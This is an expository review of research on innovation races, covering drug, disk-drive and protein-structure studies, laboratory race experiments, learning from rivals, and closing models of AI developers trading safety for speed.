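The drug company Squibb patented the ACE inhibitor captopril in 1977, and at least 11 similar drugs followed. Cockburn concludes that drug research offers many prizes instead of one. If so, a company that sees a rival succeed can still expect a return on its own programme and has less reason to panic or quit.

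### Disk drives

Researchers can also track competitors through the products they launch. Khanna did this for mainframe computers in 1995, according to *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013). In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied the disk drive industry, which he considered particularly suitable for detecting racing.

Lerner found that firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did. He connected this to Reinganum's work, in which the replacement effect can make an established firm invest less than an outsider. Lerner's finding conflicts with the models of Grossman and Shapiro and of Harris and Vickers, in which the leader usually works harder.

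Lerner adjusted for technological opportunity, firms' difficulty in raising money, and the entry and exit of firms. He also compared situations in which rivals should matter more or less. Laggards' tendency to innovate more was weaker when firms made drives for their own use and when many new firms were entering. In both cases, a firm may pay less attention to any particular competitor. If laggards innovated more only because improvement is technically easier from behind, there would be no obvious reason for this difference.

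However, a laggard that copies the leader's methods could innovate more often while spending less on research. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about which firm is likely to innovate next than about how much each firm is spending.

The age of the technology may matter too. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, when the industry went through several product generations. In the model, small firms bring their inventions to market themselves when they pioneer a new generation or improve a young one. In a mature generation, they license their inventions instead, and the leaders keep their position. A laggard's best chance of taking the lead may therefore come when a new generation begins.

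### Racing to solve protein structures

A competitor can also hurry without changing its budget, by doing fewer checks or stopping sooner. The drug companies' spending records would not show this. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this kind of hurrying in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They name only three earlier empirical studies of innovation races as notable, by Cockburn and Henderson, Lerner, and Thompson and Kuhn (2020).

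Most of these scientists use X-ray crystallography. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and record how the rays scatter. They then build a model of the protein's atoms and adjust it until it fits the data well enough. Growing better crystals and adjusting the model further both take time, so a scientist who wants to be first can save time at either stage.

The scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that checks the accuracy of every structure by the same methods. Researchers can therefore compare the quality of thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

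#### What does it cost to come second?

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared the winners and losers of races to publish the same structure. Losing teams received 21 per cent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. They were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all, according to Hill and Stein's 2023 working paper. The loser therefore keeps most of the reward, unlike in most patent-race models.

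In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model how long a team should work when it might come second. Let m be the time it spends, Q(m) the quality it reaches, P the project's potential and r the discount rate. The project is worth

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × expected share of the credit.

Working longer improves quality, but it delays the reward and raises the chance of coming second. The project's importance, P, multiplies the team's whole payoff, so it gives the team a reason to hurry only by attracting competitors.

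Suppose that quality after m years is 1 − e^(−m), which rises quickly at first and then slowly, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. A rival may have started at any time from a year before the team to a year after it, and makes the same choice of m. The best choices are these, with quality as a share of the maximum:

| Credit for coming second | 10 per cent chance of a rival | 90 per cent chance of a rival |
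|---|---|---|
| 79 per cent of the winner's | 28 months, quality 90 per cent | 21 months, quality 83 per cent |
| None | 24 months, quality 87 per cent | 9 months, quality 52 per cent |

The first row uses lost citations as the measure of lost credit. Even this mild penalty leads a team to stop seven months earlier when a rival is likely. If the loser gets nothing, the team does less than half the work it would do with little competition.

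The teams in this model can't see each other's progress, so they don't know who is ahead. This is why Hill and Stein compare the model to the memoryless patent races. Their results describe how people respond to the threat of a rival, and people may respond differently to a rival that has visibly pulled ahead.

#### Measuring a project's promise

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. They started with more than 4,000 variables that were known in advance, such as the type of protein, its organism, the gene that produces it, and the number of earlier papers about it. They then used a statistical procedure to select the variables that best predicted how often other scientists would cite the result in its first three years. The predictions explain about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rankings, so they are informative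 but far from exact.

The sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality into one index: the smallest detail that the X-ray data can distinguish (resolution), how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, and the share of the protein's building blocks that are bent at implausible angles in the model.

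Hill and Stein measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit in the archive. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the longest stage, so they are more cautious about their speed results than their quality results.

They then compared high-potential projects, at the 90th percentile of potential, with low-potential projects, at the 10th. About 6 per cent of low-potential projects ended in a race between two teams, and the share was almost 4 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an average high-potential structure would be worse than roughly three quarters of low-potential ones.

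#### Competition or difficulty?

Important proteins may be harder to solve, so the feature that attracts competitors might also lower quality directly. This is another version of the common-opportunity problem. Hill and Stein first adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, and the effect of potential shrank by only about 10 per cent.

They also compared projects with the same lead researcher, because careless scientists might choose the most exciting proteins. In this comparison, the difference in quality fell to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

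A comparison with structural-genomics groups provides a stronger test. These publicly funded teams map a wide variety of proteins and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They have less reason to worry about being beaten. If important proteins are harder to solve, these groups should also do worse on them, and any additional decline among other scientists is more likely to come from competition.

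The structural-genomics groups did produce somewhat lower quality on high-potential proteins, but the decline was much smaller. They also spent longer on these proteins, whereas other scientists spent less time. At low potential, the two kinds of team produced similar quality. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between their slopes to competition, which gives the second row of this table:

| Comparison | Time to complete | Quality |
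|---|---|---|
| High potential against low, scientists outside structural genomics | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins against others | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate because the structural-genomics groups may also compete a little. But the estimate assumes that the extra difficulty of solving important proteins is the same for both kinds of team, although the structural-genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins.

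The structural-genomics groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, mostly because they rarely wrote papers. Skipping the paper does not reduce quality, but saving time on the crystals or the model does, so fast work was not always poor work.

The last row of the table takes a different approach, comparing human proteins with other proteins. Human proteins attract more competition because they may be useful in medicine, but they are no more complex by the available measures. The comparison isolates the effect of competition if competition is the only reason for any difference in quality. That is a strong assumption, since medical usefulness could affect how scientists work in other ways.

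However, structures that actually ended up in a race were not measurably worse than the rest. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the risk of a race, and that whether one occurs is a very noisy measure of that risk. This is plausible, but it means the case for an effect on quality depends on the indirect comparisons.

#### Asking the scientists

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that held the opportunity fixed. They asked structural biologists to imagine that they had preliminary results for a project, then told a random subset that a competing team was very unlikely and the rest that one was very likely. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those told a rival was unlikely said they would take an average of 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those told one was likely.

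The effect on checking was much smaller. An index of six precautions, including repeating key experiments and proofreading the manuscript, fell by 3.4 per cent. The more important precautions, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, fell by 5 to 10 per cent. Scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip a check, and only about one in ten of those contacted completed the survey.

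A larger version of the survey covered other fields, from ecology to optics and social psychology, and drew 8,237 responses. Competition shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the quality index in nearly all of them. Among structural biologists, a project's importance had an unusually large effect on whether they expected a rival. Hill and Stein suggest that the size of this effect depends on how much researchers in a field agree about which problems are worth solving. Where nobody can tell in advance which projects will matter, important projects won't necessarily attract more competitors.

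#### Can somebody fix it later?

Rushed work does little harm if others can easily improve it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of proteins from more than 700 species. If he had rushed and surveyed only half as many, another scientist could have added the rest without repeating his work.

By contrast, suppose a team working on a protein structure could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year, but stops after six months at 3.0, which is less detailed. A second team that wants the better structure will probably need new crystals and new data, which takes another full year. Together, the two teams spend a year and a half on work that one could have done in a year.

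The difference can matter to later users. Hill and Stein cite a rule of thumb that designing a drug requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35 per cent of the structures from scientists outside structural genomics did not meet this threshold. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure does not meet it, although this is only a correlation.

Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage. Hill and Stein compare the best available version of each structure with what structural-genomics groups would probably have produced, and estimate that later work closed about 75 per cent of the gap. At $120,000 for a typical structure, they put the cost of these repairs at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A wider range of cost assumptions gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. These figures leave out the benefit of having a rough structure sooner.

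Hill and Stein give only one example from a company, AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers accidentally received half doses. The mistake probably resulted from extreme time pressure, and correcting it would have meant recruiting new volunteers and starting again.

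## What do people do in race experiments?

In most race experiments, players work hardest when they are level, as the models predict. Laggards tend to work less, but they don't quit nearly as early as they should. Players also often spend more than is profitable.

An experiment can show what causes these choices because the researcher sets the prize and the gap. In an industry, bad management may cause a firm both to fall behind and to do little research. Assigning the lagging position at random rules out that explanation. However, the players are usually students or paid online participants, a race lasts minutes instead of years, and the winner gets a few dollars.

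### Do laggards give up?

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested the race with single and double steps that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed. In the experiment, 94 people each played ten races against changing opponents. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could stand still at no cost, gain one point for 5 cents, or gain two points for 20 cents. If both players moved, each also got an extra point, which represented knowledge spillovers.

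As before, a player who is two or more points behind should quit, and the leader should then slow down to single steps. Players actually chose as follows:

| Leader's advantage | Laggard stands still | Laggard takes the double step | Leader takes the double step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21 per cent | 61 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 3 points | 33 per cent | 47 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 4 points | 53 per cent | 31 per cent | 51 per cent |
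| Prediction for all three | 100 per cent | 0 | 0 |

Laggards usually gave up once they were five or more points behind, standing still about 94 per cent of the time. But when they were two points behind, they usually gave chase, even though a lead that size should have ended the contest. Players who started a race ahead won about 95 per cent of the time, so the chase rarely succeeded. The leaders' speed is easier to justify than the laggards' chase, because slowing down is safe only if the laggard has really quit.

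Practice brought players' choices closer to the predictions in the second half of a session, whether they had started with long races or short ones. A firm that runs only one race doesn't get this practice.

Players may also find the reasoning too hard. Nelson and Ryvkin point out in *Contests with sequential moves* that people are generally bad at reasoning backwards from the end of a game, especially a long one. Preemption by a tiny lead depends on this reasoning. In the battery example, Birch quits over a week's delay only because it can work out that Alder will hold on for months at a loss. If Birch can't work this out, or doubts that Alder has worked it out, it may well stay in the race.

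### Do level players work hardest?

Players in Kassab and Xie's experiment worked hardest when they were level. In the longer races, their average effort on a scale from zero to two was 1.65 when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind.

Zizzo got less encouraging results in 2002 when he directly tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which luck affects each firm's progress. His article, also called *Racing with Uncertainty*, reports that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly didn't change with the gap in the way the model predicted, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players did invest more near the end, but this may not have been because their rival was close, since players in general invested more as they progressed. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

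Breitmoser and colleagues studied races without a finish, in which players could win many prizes. Small changes in the settings affected the players' behavior much less than the theory predicts. According to an early version of the study, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), an entrenched leader tended to emerge in all three versions of the game other than the control. Investment was highest when the players were close together.

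That peak fits the models, but it may have a different cause. Breitmoser and colleagues could explain the behaviour by assuming that players make mistakes but still choose better options more often than worse ones. In a later draft, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) attributed the peak mostly to such noisy choices, not to rivalry. A forecast that effort will rise when a gap closes could therefore be right even if the players aren't trying to escape each other.

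Level players may also agree not to race. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose their research spending jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

### What happens when competition becomes fiercer?

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014; final article 2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, turned the step-by-step model into a game for students in Zurich. In one experiment, 86 students played in pairs. A leader earned 200 points a round and a laggard earned nothing. Players who were level earned 100 points each under weak competition and nothing under fierce competition.

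Only one player could invest in each round. That player bought a chance of moving up one step, and the cost rose with the square of the chance, so a 20 per cent chance cost 24 points and a 40 per cent chance cost 96. A player who was behind had 30 percentage points added to that chance for free, to reflect the idea that copying is easier than inventing. The long version of the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and the short version had an 80 per cent chance.

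At the start of each game, every student chose what to do if the computer placed the pair level and what to do if it put that student behind. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on what kind of person falls behind.

Suppose that both players care only about their expected earnings and each expects the same of the other. The rules of the game then imply the predicted choices below. The observed averages are approximate because they come from the reported differences between treatments. All the figures are chances of success in per cent, without the laggard's free 30 points:

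| Position | Weak competition, predicted | Weak competition, observed | Fierce competition, predicted | Fierce competition, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, long game | 17 | 29 | 35 | 39 |
| Level, short game | 10 | 22 | 19 | 28 |
| Laggard, long game | 17 | 29 | 5 | 23 |
| Laggard, short game | 10 | 25 | 0 | 14 |

Fiercer competition had the predicted effects. Level players invested 35 per cent more in the long game and 28 per cent more in the short one, which is the escape-competition effect. Laggards invested 20 per cent less in the long game and 42 per cent less in the short one, which is the Schumpeterian effect. Laggards have less reason to be discouraged in a long game because they have time to catch up and then take the lead.

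The table also shows that level players invested much more than laggards under fierce competition, but no more under weak competition, where the theory predicts no difference. So in this game, a laggard that draws level should set off a burst of investment only if level players earn little. The experiment can't show whether leaders would invest more than laggards, because leaders weren't able to invest.

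In a second experiment, 118 students played games of 50 rounds. Each pair started level, and the gap between them could grow without limit. The leader's technology reached an average of 11.7 steps under weak competition, 12.2 under intermediate competition and 13.5 under fierce competition. Innovation therefore rose with each increase in competition, and the falling part of the inverted U did not appear.

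Fiercer competition also made pairs spend less time level, as the model predicts, but they were still level in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of rounds. In the 2005 model, fiercer competition raises average innovation whenever firms are level more than a third of the time, so the result is consistent with it.

### Do people overspend?

The Zurich students invested more than predicted in every position, and the excess was largest among laggards facing fierce competition. Players in the experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues also invested too much on average.

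Kassab and Xie's results show where the waste occurs. They compared the players' joint earnings with the most that each pair could have earned:

| Starting gap | Predicted loss, long race | Observed loss, long race | Predicted loss, short race | Observed loss, short race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 per cent | 27 per cent | 17 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 2 points | 0 | 20 per cent | 0 | 10 per cent |
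| 4 points | 0 | 14 per cent | 0 | 6 per cent |

Races that started level were the most wasteful, but they wasted less than the theory predicts. Kassab and Xie suggest this was because one player sometimes fell behind, which made the rest of the race less intense. In races that started with a gap, the laggard should have quit at once, so nearly all the waste was unexpected. Spending beyond what the theory predicts therefore came largely from players who kept racing when they should have stopped.

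Small stakes may partly explain this. A futile double step cost only 20 cents, and a player might pay that much just to stay in the game. A firm that would lose millions by continuing has a stronger reason to stop, although its managers may have other reasons to go on.

More rivals can also increase total spending even if each player spends less. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues cite a one-period patent race by Isaac and Reynolds (1988) that showed this pattern. In Loury's model, where firms pay for their research once at the start, the same pattern holds from two firms upwards.

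### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

In the experiments described so far, players could go faster only by spending more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) let them go faster by taking risks. Each player represented a company competing with one other. The experiment follows formal models of AI races, but the instructions describe only a "technological race" and don't mention AI.

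In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 units instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and was expected to last nine. At the end, the player who had gone further got 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

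The winner could suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from the race. The chance of a setback grew with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions. A small risk was therefore worth taking. In a nine-round race, a player who made a single unsafe choice would beat a rival who always chose safety, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even in the riskiest version.

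Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

The researchers added the version with a 10 per cent maximum after seeing these results. Players in that version made unsafe choices 64 per cent of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the regressions that adjusted for players' characteristics.

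They then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The clearest was that players tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. If a player had just chosen the safe option, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option next by 83 per cent in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and 90 per cent in the other. A player who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time. In both versions, the probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance was 0.002 or less.

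The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. Being behind went with more unsafe choices if both players had just chosen safety. This result was statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) but not when it left that choice out (p = 0.113). The direction also depended on what the players had just done. The coefficients imply these changes in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step that a player was behind:

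| Choices in the previous round | First-round choice included | First-round choice left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both players safe | 34 per cent higher | 27 per cent higher |
| Only the rival unsafe | 8 per cent higher | 4 per cent higher |
| Only the player unsafe | 16 per cent lower | 19 per cent lower |
| Both players unsafe | 19 per cent lower | 22 per cent lower |

After making an unsafe choice themselves, players were less likely to make another if they were behind than if they were ahead. This situation was common, because players made unsafe choices more than half the time. In the simpler analyses, which assumed that the gap had the same effect in every situation, players who were behind also made slightly fewer unsafe choices, but the difference was not significant.

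The researchers didn't assign the gap, either. Everyone started level, and a player got ahead by making more unsafe choices than the rival. Players who prefer the unsafe option would therefore often be in the lead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal, so "drives" in the title is stronger than their analysis supports.

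The rules may also have encouraged laggards to take risks. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe choices without danger. A stronger test would assign the starting gap at random, as Kassab and Xie did, and make laggards bear the risk of their unsafe choices.

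## What does a rival's breakthrough teach the others?

A firm that hears of a rival's success learns that it is behind, that success is possible, and sometimes how to achieve it. In nearly all the race models so far, firms know from the start how likely their research is to succeed, so a rival's success can only change the gap between them. When firms are unsure of their chances, the same news can bring a laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

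### Learning that it can be done

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which nobody knows the true hazard rate. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls because the rival is further ahead. But the firm may also conclude that the project is easier than it feared, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger.

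In the earlier two-stage battery race, research costs $1 billion a year and the hazard rate is 1 a year in each stage. In this version, the prize is $4 billion and the first stage, finding a suitable chemistry, may be impossible.

Birch thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the chemistry is possible. Finding it would put Birch one stage from the prize, a position worth $3 billion to a firm without a rival. A year of searching costs $1 billion, so the search pays only if Birch is at least 33 per cent confident. Birch therefore stays out.

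Alder is more optimistic, and one day it announces that it has found the chemistry. If Birch now completes the first stage, it will only draw level with Alder. That position is worth $1.5 billion, so Birch needs to be 67 per cent confident before it searches, twice the confidence it needed before Alder took the lead. But the announcement has raised Birch's confidence fivefold, to 100 per cent. Birch therefore joins the race, with a one in four chance of winning and an expected profit of $250 million.

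The gap matters more with the earlier prize of $2.4 billion, because a laggard loses money by searching no matter how confident it is. If Birch were 80 per cent confident and already searching, Alder's success would make it quit.

News that also reveals how Alder did it has a much larger effect. With the $4 billion prize, the outcomes are these:

| What Birch learns | What Birch does | Value of Alder's place | Value of Birch's place |
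|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays out | $3 billion | 0 |
| The chemistry is possible | Searches for it, one stage behind | $2.25 billion | $250 million |
| How to make it | Races Alder to the finished cell | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Alder's breakthrough encourages Birch only if Birch had doubts about whether success was possible. A firm that was already sure learns only that it is behind. Birch must also believe that what worked for Alder will work for Birch, which is less certain if the two firms have different equipment or skills.

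### Learning from the absence of success

Firms can also learn from a long spell without a breakthrough. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms become more pessimistic as such a spell continues, so they cut their research and may leave the race.

Suppose Alder starts 50 per cent confident that the chemistry is possible. If it searches alone for a year and finds nothing, its confidence should fall to 27 per cent. If Birch has also searched that year and would have announced a success at once, Alder's confidence should fall to 12 per cent, because two failed searches are stronger evidence than one. Malueg and Tsutsui found that, for a given level of confidence, more competitors tend to make each firm work harder. But the number of competitors also changes how quickly confidence falls, so a race with more firms may have more research than a smaller race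 at some times and less at others.

A success changes beliefs most after a long failure. It would raise Alder's confidence from 12 to 100 per cent, and firms that had given up might all return at once. But a sudden wave of research doesn't prove that firms have learned anything. In Weeds's model, one firm's start prompts its rival to begin only because the patent may soon be taken.

### Waiting to copy

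A firm may prefer to let a rival go first if it can learn so much from the rival's success. *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2008) models firms that each have a promising project and can copy any project that succeeds. Trying a project costs nothing in the model, but it commits the firm to that project for good.

Suppose Alder's project and Birch's project each have a 50 per cent chance of success. A successful project is worth $1 billion to a firm that uses it alone, or $600 million to each firm if both use it. If both firms try their projects today, each expects $500 million. But if Alder tries today, Birch can do better by waiting for the result. Birch then has a 50 per cent chance of copying a success and getting $600 million. Otherwise it tries its own project and expects $500 million, so its expected value from waiting is $550 million.

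Alder can make the same calculation, so neither firm wants to start first. One solution is for both to expect Alder to start first, but the model doesn't determine which firm should do so. If the firms have identical roles, each starts at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between starting and waiting. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, each firm's hazard rate of starting is 0.12 a year, so the first attempt comes after about four years on average. Each firm's position is then worth $300 million, although each could have had $500 million if both had started at once.

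Acemoglu and colleagues compare this waiting to a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will give way first. Firms wait only when copying a sure success is worth more than trying an untested project. If sharing a success were worth less than $500 million, both firms would start immediately.

A patent can stop firms from waiting for a rival to go first. If a copier had to pay the inventor more than $100 million, Birch would gain nothing by waiting for Alder. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, research subsidies typically can't do this. A firm collects a patent fee only when someone copies it, so the fee rewards going first without preventing useful copying.

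Copying usually costs something, and *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) shows that this cost determines whether firms rush or wait. In its model, two firms can launch a new product in a market whose size changes randomly. With the profits from the earlier factory example, a discount rate of 10 per cent, volatility of 30 per cent and no trend in market size, the paper's formulas imply that each firm waits for the other if the second can enter for less than 64 per cent of the first firm's cost, and that both rush to be first if entering second costs more. At a volatility of 60 per cent, the threshold rises to 69 per cent, so waiting becomes more likely.

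One company may face both situations. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues point out that a rival can copy most medicines cheaply unless a patent prevents it. Vaccines are much harder to copy because rivals often can't work out the production process from the finished product, and they have to run their own clinical trials.

### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

Drug trials provide good evidence of learning from rivals because companies have to register them and usually announce when they abandon a drug. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each a drug under development for one disease. All were in phase II trials, the first real test of whether a drug works. He asked whether a company was more likely to drop its project in the six months after a rival dropped one.

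The answer depended on what the two projects had in common:

| The rival's failed project | Change in the rate of dropping a project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109 per cent higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17 per cent higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies dropped 1.2 per cent of projects in an average quarter, so the first row means a rise to roughly 2.5 per cent. A competitor's failure in the same disease leaves more of the market for everyone else, yet companies were more likely to drop a project if their own drug worked the same way as the failed one. What they learned about the mechanism outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. That benefit did show up where competition was low, as companies there were less likely to drop a project after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed.

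Drug companies followed the same pattern in 2018, after Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing that failure, and Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of its own.

Two similar drugs might also fail independently at about the same time. Krieger therefore looked separately at companies whose projects had only recently entered phase II and probably had no results yet. These companies reacted very similarly. Companies were also not unusually likely to quit in the nine months before a rival's announcement. Companies with projects in phase III, the next and larger stage of testing, didn't react to phase II failures, presumably because they already had better evidence about their own drugs.

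The study doesn't measure reactions to success, which companies tend to reveal over several announcements. But if a firm's confidence falls on bad news, it has to rise on good news, or the firm should have been less confident all along. Krieger cites an estimate that 32 per cent of phase II projects advance to phase III. If advancing and failing are the only two outcomes, a success should raise a rival's confidence about twice as much as a failure lowers it. Companies may not act on good news that strongly. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* suggests that they learn from it, since competitors got more value from a biotech company's successes than the company itself did.

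### Knowledge gained and business lost

Over a longer period, a rival's research helps a firm by giving it knowledge to use and hurts it by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects by using the fact that firms with similar technology don't always sell similar products.

They measured technological closeness by comparing how two firms' patents were divided among technology classes. If half of Alder's patents were for batteries and half for motors, while all of Birch's were for batteries, their closeness would be 0.71 on a scale from zero to one. They measured how directly two firms competed by comparing their sales across industries in a similar way. For each firm, they could then add up other firms' research twice, weighting it first by closeness in technology and then by closeness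 in sales.

Bloom and colleagues found that American firms gained much more from the knowledge produced by other firms' research than they lost in business to those firms. The total return to research, counting its effects on other firms, was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and estimated the return on additional research at 57.7 per cent for society and 13.6 per cent for the firm.

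The update found that research by a firm's product rivals lowered the firm's market value and the number of patents it produced. The 2013 study had found no significant effect on patents. Firms still spent a larger share of their sales on research when their product rivals had done more research.

Part of the estimated gain may come from opportunities that reached a whole field at once. When Lucking and colleagues relied on changes in research tax credits, which alter spending for reasons unrelated to those opportunities, the estimated effect of technologically similar firms' research on a firm's market value fell by two thirds. The estimated loss from product rivals' research hardly changed. These estimates are averages over many pairs of firms, so they don't establish that the gain is larger for two firms like Alder and Birch, which share both a technology and a market.

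### Private progress

Firms can limit what rivals learn by keeping their results secret. Hopenhayn and Squintani model two firms whose inventions improve in random jumps, and each firm sees only its own jumps. At any time, either firm can patent what it has and end the game. Waiting may bring a better invention, but it costs money and gives the rival time to patent first.

In the model's equilibrium, a firm patents as soon as its invention is good enough, and that standard falls over time. Suppose Alder's rival, Birch, has patented nothing after two years. Alder can't tell whether Birch has made little progress or is about to file. But Birch has had two years of chances to improve its invention, so Alder becomes more worried about losing and more willing to patent a modest result.

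A rival's silence therefore has opposite meanings depending on whether firms disclose their successes. If they announce every success immediately, silence suggests that the problem is hard, but if they keep successes to themselves, a long silence may mean that the rival is close to finishing.

Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that leaks lead to earlier and less significant patents, because secrecy reduces the fear of preemption. Stronger patent rights may lead firms to wait longer before disclosing anything when research is costly compared with developing the product, because they raise the value of a better future invention as well as today's.

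### Announcing a result as a move in the race

A firm that can choose when to reveal a success should consider how its rival will react. When the prize was $4 billion, Alder's announcement brought Birch into the race and cost Alder $750 million. Alder would have done better to say nothing until it finished the cell. Choi suggests his model may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. Alder may want to hide that its technology exists at all, unlike the leader that holds back its technology only to prevent copying.

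With the $2.4 billion prize, Alder wants Birch to know about its breakthrough. Alder's place in the race is worth $1.05 billion if Birch stays until the end, but $1.4 billion if the news makes Birch quit. Alder would then gain by claiming a success even if it had none, so Birch has good reason to ask for proof. But if the proof gave away the chemistry, Birch would draw level and stay in, and the value of Alder's place would fall to $700 million. An announcement meant to discourage a rival therefore works best when it demonstrates the result without revealing the method.

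When a firm reveals progress it has kept secret, the gap between it and its rival may have opened months earlier. The announcement changes only the rival's beliefs, and the rival can't respond before then. Comparing the rival's spending just before and just after the breakthrough could therefore show no reaction, even if the rival reacts strongly after the announcement.

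## How does the risk of disaster change the race?

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a firm is losing the race. If the technology could also cause a disaster that harms every competitor, firms have to weigh speed against safety. In some models, two firms that are level take the greatest risks, while in others they slow down together. The result depends mainly on whether each firm can see what its rival is doing and respond in time.

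### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an early model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If the winner has chosen a safety of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

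A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The laggard therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that much safety, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.6 results in a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 in a 90 per cent chance. If the teams are level, they give up all safety and disaster is certain.

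Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in the stated range, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
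| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Enmity of 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |

In the last row, the danger falls when teams that already know their own capability also learn their rival's. This knowledge leads teams with similar capability to cut safety, but it lets a team that is far ahead be more careful. Which effect is larger depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters.

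A laggard's progress can also be dangerous when the competitors are countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard in a highly adversarial relationship may use it while still behind.

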